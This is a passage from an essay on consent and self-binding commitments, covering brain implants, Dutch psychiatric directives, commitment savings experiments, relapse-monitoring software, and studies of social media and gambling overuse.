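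Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can learn from others. A person who has never been divorced can still form a sensible expectation of it by asking people who have. Paul answers that such reports describe how things went for others, who may be quite different from the person asking. The NeuroVista trial supports Paul, since a new participant could not have known whether she would react like Leggett or like Galvin.

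Still, reports become more useful when researchers find out which patients react in which way. The participant who became depressed had never seen herself as an epileptic, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might decline to implant people whose self-image conflicts with their illness. One case is weak support for this. Deep brain stimulation has been studied in more patients. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* cites a French study from 2006 in which, two years after the operation, 65% of patients had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers. A patient can take those figures into account without knowing what it is like to want to leave her husband, but she can't learn from them whether she should defer to a future self who would want to.

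Richard Pettigrew takes up that problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person give weight to the preferences of her past, present and future selves and choose the option with the best weighted total. Suppose that Ruth, before she installs the app, rates a year with it at 30 points and a year without it at 50. If she installs it, she will come to rate that year at 70. If she doesn't, her ratings stay as they are. With w as the weight on her present self, the app scores

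30w + 70(1 − w),

and life without it scores 50. The two are level when w is one half, so she should decline if her present self counts for more than that.

This at least makes the disagreement explicit, but it needs a common scale for the satisfactions of two rather different people. It also favours anyone who can make the later self very pleased. If the provider raised the later rating to 130, the calculation would favour the app even with three-quarters of the weight on Ruth's present self, because 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 130 = 55. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to future selves who share fewer of their present values. That would protect Ruth somewhat, though she would have to guess how far her values would change.

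Paul suggests that people can choose for the sake of discovery. They can't know whether they will like a new life, but they can decide whether they want to find out what it is like and who they will become. This fits many people's reasons for emigrating or having children. But it is a weak guide to what to choose, because a disastrous experience would be a discovery too. It also gives people hardly any reason to stay once they have begun. Leggett could have agreed to the implant to find out what life with it was like, but she would not have learned from that how she would feel about losing it.

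### Consent to psychedelic therapy

Therapists who give patients psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, have had to think about this. Smith and Sisti's *Ethics and ego dissolution* (2021) argues that the usual consent process for psychiatric drugs leaves out too much. Patients may lose the sense of being a separate self, or feel that they have met God. Some come away with a different personality or view of the world as well as fewer symptoms. Smith and Sisti propose a fuller consent process in which the therapist discusses these possibilities with the patient, and they supply prompts for the conversation. An atheist, for instance, could think about how she would feel if she became religious. She still wouldn't know what the experience was like, but she could refuse a treatment that might change her in a way she dreads.

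Trials usually include several meetings before the drug session and several afterwards, which gives the patient time to reconsider. But once she has swallowed the drug, she cannot stop its effects for several hours. Touch is a particular worry, since a frightened patient may want the therapist to hold her hand, and a drugged patient is easy to exploit. The code of ethics of the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, which sponsored trials of MDMA therapy, tells therapists to get consent to touch before the patient takes the drug and again just before touching her, and to agree with her on a word or gesture that means stop. *Essentials of Informed Consent to Psychedelic Medicine* (Marks et al., 2024) also recommends discussing touch beforehand.

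Under this rule, consent that the patient gives only while drugged is not enough to permit touch, but a refusal at any time is enough to stop it. Letting any refusal count is easy to justify for touch because stopping does little harm. The rule would be much harder to apply to the Dutch patient, since a manic man who insists on leaving hospital may ruin himself.

### When later approval is evidence

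Many people defend a transformative choice by saying that those who made it are glad they did. How much this proves depends on whether they would also have said so if the choice had been bad for them. Suppose that 1,000 people enter an arrangement that leaves half of them better off and half worse off, but makes nearly everyone fond of it. Afterwards, 98% of those it helped and 95% of those it harmed endorse it.

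| | Endorse it | Regret it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Worse off | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Total | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

Before asking a given person, an observer should put the chance that she is better off at 50%. If she endorses the arrangement, the chance rises to 490/965, or 50.8%. Her endorsement is almost no evidence. Regret is rarer and more informative, since 25 of the 35 people who regret it, or 71%, are worse off. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

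odds after endorsement = odds before × P(endorses, if better off) ÷ P(endorses, if worse off).

Here the odds start at 1 and the endorsement multiplies them by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which raises the chance from 50% to about 51%. If only 30% of the people it harmed endorsed it, the same endorsement would raise the chance to 77%.

A satisfaction survey doesn't solve this problem. In the example, 98% of people would be satisfied if the arrangement helped everybody, and 95% would be satisfied if it harmed everybody. A company that reported 96% satisfaction would have shown very little unless somebody had measured both of those rates precisely.

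We therefore need to know how often people endorse something that has harmed them. That rate was probably high for the Dutch patient when he was manic, so his doctors were right to give more weight to the opinion he gave with the stimulation off. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications, describes a more puzzling case. Stimulation did nothing for one woman's obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her noticeably happier, and she asked her doctors to continue it. They should count her happiness as a benefit even though they had not intended it. But if the current lifts her mood directly, she might want it even if the rest of her life was going badly, so her doctors would also need to know about her work, money and family.

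Leggett's endorsement is much better evidence. The device did not make everyone fond of it, as Galvin's reaction shows, and Leggett's seizures stopped, which her doctors could check. She also held to her view for years after the removal, when the device could no longer affect her. Her persistence would be weak evidence by itself, since people who give up smoking may miss it for years. If Ruth says that her app has been good for her, an observer would want to know how often users say so when they are sleeping badly and have lost their friends. Asking her again after some time away, once the first grief had passed, would also help.

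Later approval can be sincere and well informed without showing that the choice was right. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenager who is deciding whether to have a baby now. If she does, she will be glad she did, because she will love the child. But she doesn't have that attachment yet, and she may have excellent reasons to wait.

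Later approval cannot supply consent that was missing at the start. A surgeon who puts in an implant without asking has wronged the patient, even if the patient is later delighted with it. The patient's approval can authorise what happens from then on. When Leggett said she wanted to keep her device, she was a competent adult deciding about her own body, and she did not have to prove that the implant had been good for her.

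## Psychiatric directives and savings contracts that bind a later self

Unlike Leggett, who wanted her doctors to act on what she told them, some people ask their doctors in advance to discount what they will say later. A person with bipolar disorder may know from experience that when manic she will feel wonderful, spend money she doesn't have and refuse treatment. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) gives the example of someone who, while well, asks a hospital to admit her against her will if her partner or a friend notices certain behaviour.

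Ethicists call such an instruction a self-binding directive or, as in the proposals for pig-organ recipients, a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without going to them. A patient can write an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone, but she draws up a self-binding one with her treatment team. According to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. A self-binding directive is meant to stop the patient from leaving, whereas research volunteers keep the right to withdraw even in quarantine.

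### How the Dutch law works

The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law provides for self-binding directives. It has done so since 2008, and the rules moved to a new act on compulsory mental health care in 2020.

Suppose a teacher in Utrecht has had two manic episodes that both began with sleepless nights and ended in debt. Under the Dutch government's text of the act, she can make a directive if she is at least 16 and able to weigh her own interests in the matter. She writes it with the clinician in charge of her care. It must include the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care, the treatment she accepts and for how long, the circumstances in which the treatment ends, which relatives or friends to contact, and an expiry date. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she has capacity. Then she, her clinician and the institution's medical director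 sign the directive, and the director sends a copy to the public prosecutor.

A year later she stops sleeping, orders a grand piano and says she has never felt better. Her partner rings the clinic. The clinic has to ask the prosecutor to apply for a court authorisation, because the directive does not entitle it to fetch her. A psychiatrist who is independent of the clinic and has not treated her for at least a year examines her. A judge then hears her and her lawyer, and applies the same test as for any compulsory patient. Her disorder must be causing serious harm, voluntary care must be impossible, and the treatment must be proportionate, likely to work and no more burdensome than necessary. A first authorisation lasts six months at most.

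The directive mainly gets her a faster ruling, because the judge has three working days to decide instead of three weeks. But the prosecutor can take up to four weeks before that, and a manic person with a credit card could run up large debts in that time. If the danger is immediate, the mayor can order emergency care, but she wrote the directive so that someone would step in before things got that bad. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that very few people complete one and that doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025), some critics call the act a "bureaucratic monster". The Dutch government has drafted amendments meant to make it more workable.

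The teacher can change or revoke her directive only by the procedure she used to make it. An independent expert must again certify her capacity, which makes sense because a directive she could revoke while manic would be worthless. Her clinician and the medical director must apparently sign the revocation too. So even when she is well, she needs the signatures of the people whose power over her she wants to end. The certificate of capacity seems a sufficient safeguard, and it is hard to see what the two signatures add.

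Under Dutch law, a person who is well can use an advance directive to bind her later self to accept treatment, but she can't reliably use one to refuse it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors can override the refusals in a directive if the patient's case meets the criteria for compulsory care. If the reason for honouring directives is that the well self knows best, her refusals should count for as much as her requests.

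### Whether the patient must have lost capacity

According to Nauta and Meynen, Dutch doctors must respect the wishes of a competent patient unless her life is in danger or she seriously endangers others. So the directive probably has little force until she loses capacity. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* defends a similar model. The patient describes what losing capacity looks like in her case, which helps doctors recognise it, but they can enforce the directive only after assessing her and finding that she lacks capacity.

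Other proposals would let doctors act sooner. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that advocates usually want these contracts enforced while the patient is probably still legally competent. Acting sooner may do more good, because the teacher may have spent her savings by the time she plainly lacks capacity. But her doctors would then be locking up a competent adult because she once agreed to it. A directive that takes effect only after she has lost capacity is much easier to defend, because she can no longer make a competent decision for it to override.

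### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. Among the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82% were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of these said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who has given mental health staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

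About half of the 65 opponents raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Two in five thought their judgement while ill was still valid, and the same proportion objected that overriding it was disrespectful or breached their rights. One opponent felt happy and productive when manic and found depression far more destructive. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered mania as well. Another had controlling relatives and feared what they might do with a directive.

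The survey shows that self-binding appeals to many patients, but 77% probably overestimates support for compulsory treatment. Only 5.6% of the patients and carers on the mailing list completed a questionnaire. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, then asked whether others should respect a person's care plan even if she no longer agreed with it while ill. It did not mention force. However, a third of those who gave reasons had experienced detention, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents, so many supporters knew what they were endorsing.

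Writing a directive is voluntary, but that protects the opponents only if they can decline without repercussions. The respondent who enjoys mania had good reason to worry about this, since a patient may find it hard to refuse a psychiatrist who controls the rest of her treatment.

### Savings accounts that clients chose to lock

Economists can run randomized experiments on self-binding with money more easily than psychiatrists can with treatment. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients a new savings account. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. It also sold clients a locked money box that only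 the bank had the key to, although anyone could have broken it open.

Of the clients who received the offer, 28% accepted. A year later, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group that received the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to 81% of what clients had held before. However, half of those who opened an account paid in nothing after the opening deposit, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it. A third group had been visited and encouraged to save but not offered a lock. The average gain over that group was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though clients offered the lock were somewhat more likely to save more.

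In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a stricter contract at another Philippine bank. Clients promised to deposit a fixed sum every week or two and chose the penalty they would pay if they fell three instalments behind. Take-up was 27%. The offer raised average savings by about 429 pesos, nearly three times as much as the offer of a locked account did. Yet 55% of the clients who signed defaulted and paid the penalty, typically about a day's wage.

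John also reviewed earlier experiments, including one in which smokers put money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later.

| Contract | Take-up | Average effect of the offer | Clients who followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 411 pesos more in a year | 50% made another deposit |
| Locked account (John) | 42% | 148 pesos more in about 4½ months | 21% made another deposit |
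| Instalments with a penalty (John) | 27% | 429 pesos more in about 4½ months | 45% finished the plan |
| Smokers' deposit | 11% | quitting up by 3 percentage points | 34% passed the test |

The averages combine two very different groups. In John's instalment account, 51 clients completed every payment, and two-thirds of them asked to do it again. The other 63 defaulted, and 35 of those stopped right after the opening deposit. Defaults caused by illness or lost wages should have been spread more evenly over the months. John concludes that many clients had chosen a penalty too small to keep them paying.

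A simplified version of her model shows how this can happen. Suppose that making a deposit costs a client 100 pesos of spending today and will be worth 130 pesos to her later. When the moment comes, she counts later benefits at only a fraction β of their value. With a penalty D for skipping, she makes the deposit if

130β + D ≥ 100.

If she believes that β is 0.7, she will think a penalty of 9 pesos is enough, because 0.7 × 130 = 91. She won't choose a much larger one, since she might fall ill and have to pay it anyway. But if β is really 0.5, she needs a penalty of 35 pesos. With a penalty of only 9, she skips the deposit and loses the 9 pesos as well. A client who knew her β would either choose 35 or not sign up. In the experiment, 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

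These clients seem to have understood the contract, and nobody hid the penalty from them. They mispredicted their own behavior, and a clearer description of the account would not have corrected that. Patients with bipolar disorder may be better able to predict theirs, because someone who has been through several episodes has seen what she does when she is manic. The Philippine clients had presumably failed to save before, but few can have known how they would respond to a small penalty.

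### Which self has authority

Even a contract that works has to be justified to the person it binds. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that adults should be free to run their own lives partly because their choices are good evidence of what they find desirable or at least bearable. In the extreme case, a man who sells himself into slavery gives up every later choice, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. The principle of freedom, Mill writes, cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". He adds that perhaps no contracts except those about money should be wholly irrevocable. On that view, the locked savings account is acceptable, but the teacher's directive should include some way to revoke it.

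In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg objects that Mill confuses a person's right to decide with how much freedom he ends up with. A sovereign country can give up its sovereignty by merging with another. Likewise, if a person is sovereign over his own life, he may choose to give up his freedom. Feinberg still thinks the state may presume that slave contracts are never voluntary and refuse to enforce them. Anyone who offers to sign one is very likely to be desperate, deceived or confused, the tests for this are unreliable, and a mistake would be terrible.

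This seems the better argument, because it explains why less drastic commitments can be acceptable. The Dutch directive addresses Feinberg's worry fairly well. An outside expert checks that the teacher is capable when she signs, the directive expires, and a wrongful admission, though bad, ends within months. The directive also partly addresses Mill's objection, since she gives up some weeks of freedom in the hope of getting the rest of her life back. Nauta and Meynen note that one aim of compulsory care under Dutch law is to restore autonomy.

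Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harder case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking for her consent is a corrupted later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to consent.

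Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and that the older man cannot release her from it. This fits his view that a person's connection to his later self weakens as his beliefs and character change. But the older man isn't ill. He may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as learning that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders, and he is the one who has to live with the result. The young man dismisses any such reasons before hearing them when he calls his later self corrupted.

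The teacher's case differs from the nobleman's because she will recover within a few months and have to pay for the piano. She has also been manic twice, so she knows the state she is planning for better than the nobleman knows middle age. But these differences favor her directive only if she regards mania as an interruption to her life. The survey respondent who felt happy and productive when manic did not see it that way, and a directive that this person signed under pressure would look more like the nobleman's document.

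In the savings experiments, neither self is ill or transformed. A client plans to save for a fiesta in June, but in March she wants to spend the money. Economists usually side with the self who planned to save, and there is some evidence that clients did too. When 110 of Ashraf and colleagues' date-based accounts matured, clients left the money locked up in all but one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of those accounts probably held little more than the opening deposit.

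### Software that enforces a commitment

Very little has been written about using AI to enforce a commitment like the teacher's. Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues (2021) consider it for psychiatric directives in a conceptual article, *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest that software could look for signs of a relapse in data from a patient's phone, such as how much she moves about or talks to people, and alert her doctors if she has agreed to this. It could also assess whether her directive covers her situation and, if not, work out what she would prefer. They recommend that she choose which symptoms it monitors and who sees the results, and that a professional always check its advice.

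About ten studies have tested AI for detecting relapses of psychosis using data from sources such as phones, smartwatches and social media. Trials have not yet shown that this monitoring improves people's health. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most people are well in any one week. Suppose 1,000 people with directives carry a monitoring app and ten of them are becoming manic this week. The app detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. Only nine of the 59 alarms, or 15%, are genuine. A nurse could reasonably ring all 59 people. If the app could start compulsory treatment by itself, it would send about 50 well people to hospital in a week, and the average well user would set it off two or three times a year.

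The teacher might still want such an app, since it could detect her sleepless nights before her partner noticed them. That would save time at the start of the Dutch procedure, when somebody has to recognize that she is ill. Most of the later delay comes from steps that protect her, including the outside psychiatrist's assessment and the court hearing, and an app could not shorten those without weakening them.

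Mouchabac and colleagues warn that software's prediction of what a patient prefers could influence the doctor who is deciding whether she can speak for herself. If the prediction is wrong, the error could reinforce itself until everyone permanently disregards her actual wishes. Software that detects relapse could create a similar problem. If the app treats irritability, or an attempt to switch it off, as a sign of relapse, a well patient who is tired of being monitored will appear to be relapsing.

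A human enforcer can also make an exception that nobody foresaw. The nobleman's wife could decide that the peasants would be better off if he kept the land, whereas an automatic transfer would go through regardless. But a manic patient can be very persuasive, and software that doesn't respond to her pleas may keep the commitment in place when her husband would give in. The wax in the sailors' ears kept them from hearing Ulysses plead, but it would also have kept them from hearing him if the ship had caught fire. It seems sensible to have software enforce a commitment by default and to let a person waive it.

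How the enforcer makes money matters at least as much. John sent the penalties to charity because many people distrusted banks and might otherwise have seen the account as a way to make money from them. StickK, a website for commitment contracts, also lets penalties go to charity. A company that kept the penalties would earn the most from customers who overrate their self-control, because they sign up readily, choose penalties too small to deter them, and then pay. Gyms already make money in a similar way. A study that John cites found that fewer than a quarter of members on annual contracts went often enough to make the flat fee worthwhile. With enough data on its customers' behaviour, a company might predict better than they could which of them would fail, and offer contracts to those people.

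Companies can also profit from the lock. In John's locked account, clients who chose a target amount and then stopped saving could not get their money out. After two years without a deposit, the bank could start charging dormancy fees until nothing was left. Such fees are common in the Philippines, and nobody designed the account to have this effect, but the poorest savers stood to lose everything they had put in.

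Suppose Ruth asks her companion app to refuse to talk to her after eleven at night, much as a gambler can ask a casino to turn him away. The provider has a reason to enforce this loosely, because she spends less time on the app whenever it refuses. Now suppose that in a good month she agrees that the app should make her wait two weeks if she ever tries to delete it while upset. The provider has every reason to enforce this strictly and to judge that she is upset whenever she tries to leave.

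The Dutch clinic may also have an interest in keeping its patient, but it has to persuade a prosecutor, an outside psychiatrist and a judge. Ruth's provider would write the terms, watch for the signs, decide that they had appeared and keep her subscription money while she waited. If a delay like this is acceptable at all, someone who earns nothing from it should decide when it applies, and Ruth should be able to cancel it whenever she is calm.

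## Social media and gambling products that people use more than they want

Ruth might ask her app to turn her away after eleven at night because she expects to want something then that she doesn't want now. People had this problem with slot machines and social media long before companion apps. A social media feed is also an AI-managed arrangement, since a recommendation system picks what each user sees next. Over five billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day. The companies could argue that users consent each day by opening the app.

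How much a person wants to use an app depends partly on when you ask her. Economists use the term present bias for the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. In a simple model, a person with present bias counts later benefits and costs at only a fraction β of their value. Suppose another hour of scrolling tonight is worth 10 points of fun and costs 14 points of tiredness tomorrow. In the afternoon, both are in the future, so β shrinks them equally and she plans an early night. At eleven, the fun is immediate and only the tiredness shrinks. If β is 0.6, the tiredness counts for 8.4 points and she keeps scrolling, as she would with any β below 10/14, or about 0.71. She could therefore use the app every night even though she disapproves of it every afternoon.

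### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much more people use social media than they want to. In spring 2020 they recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones or social media, so as not to attract people already worried about either. About 3.3 million people saw the adverts and 26,101 clicked. The participants, American adults with Android phones, installed an app called Phone Dashboard that recorded their phone use. After screening and a few dropouts, 1,933 people remained in the data. They spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

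Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want more of it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where she uses more than she would have chosen in advance. They tested for each with a separate treatment.

To test for habit, they offered a quarter of the participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This was equivalent to $2.50 for each hour given up. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. Without habit, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

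The participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. Cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier, because use is habit-forming. On average they predicted the bonus's lasting effect quite well, but while they waited they cut their use by only about five minutes a day. That is 12% of the reduction the economists' model implies for people who act on what they know about habit.

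To detect self-control problems, the economists gave 60% of participants the option of setting daily time limits on their apps. New limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before they were tempted. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some participants could then extend the limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Of those offered the option, 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep the function for three more weeks, which people who already used their apps as much as they intended would have no reason to do.

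Habit makes a self-control problem worse over time, because tonight's extra half hour leaves her wanting more tomorrow. In a simplified version of the model, each minute of regular daily use creates an appetite for m more minutes. Temptation that directly adds 22 minutes a day then adds, in the long run,

22 + 22m + 22m² + … = 22 ÷ (1 − m).

If m is about 0.54, the total is 48 minutes, or 31% of all use. Allcott and colleagues estimate the same total with their full model.

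The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. It may be too low for these participants, because it assumes the limits fully cured their self-control problems, when in fact people often gave themselves more time. If they had kept strictly to their limits, they would have cut their use by about 53 minutes a day instead of 22. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The study also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos made up so much of social media, and it included nobody under 18.

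If the estimate is roughly right, people would have chosen about two-thirds of their use in advance. Watching a user scroll for two and a half hours doesn't reveal which minutes she would have chosen. The experiment suggests that a better way to find out is to ask her the day before and make her answer binding. The Dutch patient's doctors did something similar when they asked him while the stimulation was off.

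### Whether "addiction" is the right word

A common objection is that people now use the word "addiction" for any habit they feel slightly guilty about. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (Satchell et al., 2021) makes this point by taking the kind of questions researchers use to diagnose social media addiction and adapting them to ask about spending time with friends in person. By that standard, 69% of the 807 participants would count as addicted to spending time with friends.

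Some data from Allcott and colleagues' experiment could equally support the objectors. In the baseline survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience the researchers class as a sign of moderate addiction, such as checking their phone as soon as they woke up. But 42% thought they used their phone the right amount, and only 19% thought it made their life worse. Cutting down improved people's concentration slightly and had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

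Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, accept much of this. They point out that the standard American manual of mental disorders recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so an average describes few of them well. They estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it.

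The objection is a good reason not to treat heavy users as ill or incompetent. But a healthy person can also use an app more than she meant to, so her use doesn't prove that she consented to all of it. The brief's distinction between addictive and engaging features is more useful here than a diagnosis. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would choose to have it. By this test, an absorbing series might be engaging and autoplay addictive, though both keep people watching.

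The test assumes that people's plans are a better guide to what they want than what they end up doing, which isn't always true. Plenty of people plan to spend the evening improving their Italian and are happy that they watched videos instead. But most participants kept their limits for weeks when they could have dropped them, which suggests that they meant what they had planned. The half hour or so a day by which they exceeded those limits is harder to interpret. Some of it was presumably weak self-control, and some was presumably use they had a good reason for, such as answering a message from a sister.

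### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Present bias can lead people to use a product more than they want, but social media can also trap people who have no trouble with self-control, because everyone they know is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students.

They asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They told her that they might later offer a randomly chosen sum, and would do so only if her answers implied that she would take it. Exaggerating could therefore cost her an offer she wanted. They then asked what she would need if they were also asking the other participants at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what she would pay, or need to be paid, for all of them to deactivate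 together, herself included. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives these averages for current users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to be paid to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Needs to be paid to leave when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Relative to being on TikTok with everyone else, leaving alone is worth −$55 to the average user and everyone leaving is worth +$24. The student is off TikTok in both cases, so the $79 difference is what she loses over four weeks because the others are still on it. In the inequality for Ruth's choice, S > O − C, the other students lower O, the value of life outside, by staying on TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they stayed on a platform they would like to see switched off, 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram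 users mainly cited the fear of missing out.

This makes individual exit a poor test of consent. Any of these students could delete TikTok in a minute for free, so an enforceable right to leave would give them nothing new. A student who stays shows that she prefers having TikTok to being the only one without it. She may still wish that nobody had it, but she can't bring that about by deleting her own account.

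Students' willingness to pay suggests that the trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, but their stated opinions suggest the reverse. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 57% of Instagram users who said the same about Instagram. But 60% of TikTok users would have paid to have it switched off on campus for four weeks. Some may want a month's break from TikTok without wanting to abolish it. College students live unusually close together, so other adults would probably pay different amounts.

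People can sometimes leave a product as a group when they can't leave it individually. In a pledge called Wait Until 8th, American parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. Ruth's situation is different because she wouldn't miss any gossip if she deleted her companion. But if enough people in her city spent their evenings with companions, she would have fewer people to go out with.

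### Slot machines built for long sessions

The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would feel left out if they stopped using social media, but a slot-machine player, playing alone, could leave without anyone noticing. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes how manufacturers and casinos in Las Vegas keep people playing. The industry measures success partly by "time on device", which is how long a player stays at a machine. Designers replaced the lever with a button and coins with credit, which removed most of the pauses when a player might have thought about stopping. An experienced video poker player can finish a hand every three or four seconds.

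Other features affect what the player believes. On a machine that takes small bets on many lines at once, she might stake a dollar, win back 30 cents and hear the music for a win, though she has lost 70 cents. The reels can also mislead her. For each reel, a chip picks a random number that determines where the reel stops. Suppose a machine has three reels, each with 22 visible positions, one of them a jackpot symbol, and the chip chooses among 64 numbers. If only one number stops a reel at the jackpot, the chance of three jackpots is 1 in 64³, or 1 in 262,144. To someone looking at the reels, it appears to be 1 in 22³, or 1 in 10,648. The manufacturer can assign many of the other numbers to the blanks just above and below the jackpot, so the player often sees it narrowly miss.

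In terms of informed consent, this is a failure of comprehension that the manufacturer deliberately caused. Correcting it might not change much, though, because many of the heavy players Schüll met knew they would lose. They played to stay in what they called the zone, an absorbed state in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. A big win could even annoy them by interrupting it.

The industry can therefore say that it gives players what they want, and while they are at the machine that may well be true. But a company that tests thousands of small changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions will tend to find whatever keeps people in that state playing, whether or not they would endorse it afterwards, and even if the company doesn't intend to harm anyone. Allcott and colleagues note that social media companies also continuously refine their products by testing different versions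 on users, and unlike a casino, the app is in the user's pocket all day.

### Gamblers who ask to be kept out

Some gamblers deal with this by signing up to a self-exclusion scheme, a register of people whom casinos or betting companies must refuse to serve. Missouri began one in 1996. Enrolment was for life, and anyone on the list who entered a casino risked arrest for trespass. In Britain, every licensed online gambling company must belong to a scheme called GAMSTOP. A gambler chooses to be shut out for six months, a year or five years, and she can't cancel early.

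People on self-exclusion registers can often still gamble. Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, interviewed 113 people who had joined the Missouri list four to ten years earlier. Half of those who had tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded. Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) surveyed people who were excluding themselves from a casino in Quebec. Of those who had done so before, 36% had gone back during the earlier ban, typically about six times, and half had gambled elsewhere. Casino staff had to recognise faces from photographs. An online register can match names and dates of birth, which is harder to evade, but it doesn't cover unlicensed sites, and some of those advertise to people on the register.

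Even so, most of the Missouri interviewees said they gambled less and had fewer problems than before. Nelson and colleagues think signing up helped more than the enforcement did. They may be right, but people tend to sign up at their lowest point, when many would have improved anyway. Those who did badly may also have been less willing to talk to researchers.

Self-exclusion is much easier to justify than the directives and contracts that hold a person in place. Someone GAMSTOP shuts out after she has recovered misses some bets, whereas someone a hospital wrongly detains loses her freedom. A scheme that binds people to stay out can therefore have looser safeguards than one that binds them to stay in, provided that being excluded does them little harm. It might do considerable harm to an isolated person whose companion app is her main comfort.

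The British scheme also improves on Ruth's eleven o'clock rule by covering every licensed company at once. If Ruth's app blocked her, she could open a different one. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, time limits reduced use of the six targeted apps and browsers by 22 minutes a day, but people spent 12 more minutes on other apps.

### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. According to Allcott and colleagues, hers was the first of thousands of such suits to reach trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In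 August a federal appeals court let more than 3,000 other suits go ahead (The Straits Times, *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026). Because the Los Angeles plaintiff started using the platforms as a child, the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat an adult who knew that the product was hard to stop using.

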